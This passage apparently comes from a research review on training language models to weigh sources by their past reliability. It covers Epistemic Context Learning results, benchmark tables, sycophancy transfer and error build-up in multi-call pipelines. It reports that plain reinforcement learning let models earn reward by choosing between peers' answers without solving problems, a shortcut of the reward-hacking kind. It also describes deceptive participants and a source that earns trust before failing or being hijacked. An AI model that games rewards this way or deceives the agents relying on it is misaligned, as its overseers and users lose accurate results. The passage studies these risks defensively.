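When a model can't judge an answer, it may still be able to judge the source by that source's past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this. The prompt contains five earlier questions and then a new one, each with every participant's answer. The earlier answers aren't marked right or wrong, so the model has to work that out too.

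The researchers first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, in a test where one participant had always been right and the other always wrong. Two 3B models became more accurate in most settings. But their accuracy usually changed little when the researchers reversed the participants' roles on the new question, so the models must have been judging mostly the new answers rather than using the history to decide whom to trust.

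The training also made the models dependent on the group. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached 73.0% when one of the two participants was right, but only 5.4% when both were wrong. A version trained to work alone scored 64.9%. Since one participant had always been right during training, the model could earn its reward by choosing between the two answers without solving the problem.

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two calls:

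1. The first call reads only the history. It summarizes how reliable each participant has been and names the most trustworthy one.
2. The second call reads this profile in place of the history, along with the new question and answers, and gives the final answer.

In training, the first call earns a reward for naming the right participant and the second for a correct answer. Separating the calls is important because it prevents the first from choosing a participant based on the new answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 73.0% to 81.1% with two calls, but fell to 62.2% when the researchers gave both rewards to a single call.

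The main test used four participants, who explained their answers. In the ordinary setting, one participant was a strong model and the other three were weak ones. In the deceptive setting, one participant always argued for the right answer and the other three for wrong ones. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The two Qwen models were trained with reinforcement learning in every condition, while the others only received the prompts.

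| Model | Alone | Ordinary group, no history | Ordinary group, profile | Deceptive group, no history | Deceptive group, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 78.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 71.1 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 98.9 |

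Profiles helped most when the other participants were deceptive. The test set had only 90 questions, so GPT-5.2's gains amount to five more correct answers in the deceptive setting and one more in the ordinary setting. Profiles usually helped on 40 GPQA questions too, but Qwen3-8B gained just one correct answer in the deceptive setting.

The deceptive setting also makes the task easier in one respect, because one participant is always right and a model that identifies and copies it would score 100%. High accuracy there shows that the model can find a reliable source, but not that it would notice that source's mistakes. When the researchers reversed the participants' reliability on the new question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. This confirms that it used the profile and that a source with a good record can mislead it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a participant could earn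 trust and later fail or come under an attacker's control.

A profile describes a source's average reliability, but in a pipeline the reliability of the individual claim may matter more. In the free-bus example, the research call could have been right a hundred times before and still have guessed the number of passengers. The statement that it "found no recent figure" would be more useful to the next call than its track record.

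### Transfer from users to other sources

Developers already train models to be less sycophantic toward users. If that training also made models more skeptical of documents and other models, pipelines would benefit without extra work. The evidence on whether it does is indirect. Kumar and Chopra found partly separate internal directions for deference to sources and to users, which suggests that reducing one may leave much of the other. But they altered the models' activations and didn't compare models before and after training against sycophancy.

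Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found some transfer in the opposite direction when they trained models on dialogues with other models, then tested them with a user who replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% without the training, but stayed at about 73% with the balanced version. However, the user offered no alternative answer or argument, which makes this challenge easier to resist than a detailed message that supports a wrong conclusion.

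A direct test would train a model to resist wrong claims from users, then attribute the same claims to a user, a document and another model, and measure resistance and receptivity for each. None of the studies cited here does this.

### Trained models in longer chains

No study cited here puts a specially trained model into a chain of three or more calls and counts the errors in the final output. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested pairs of models in conversation, and the other two training studies tested single decisions. Gong and colleagues ran a small trial with a chain of three calls, but the models had no special training. The chain scored 0.50 on 30 questions, compared with 0.42 for a single call.

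Results from a single handoff don't predict what would happen in a chain. Suppose training makes a receiver reject half of the wrong claims it reads. If three such receivers judge independently, only 12.5% of wrong claims get past all three. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same claims, 50% get through. Wrongful rejections also add up, so three independent receivers that each reject 10% of correct claims would together reject about 27% of them.

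These three training methods also don't reward a model for saying that a claim is unchecked, which longer chains require. They score a model on whether it correctly answers questions with known answers. The writing call in the free-bus pipeline can't find the right answer, so a suitably skeptical model would state that the $24 million is based on a passenger count nobody has checked.
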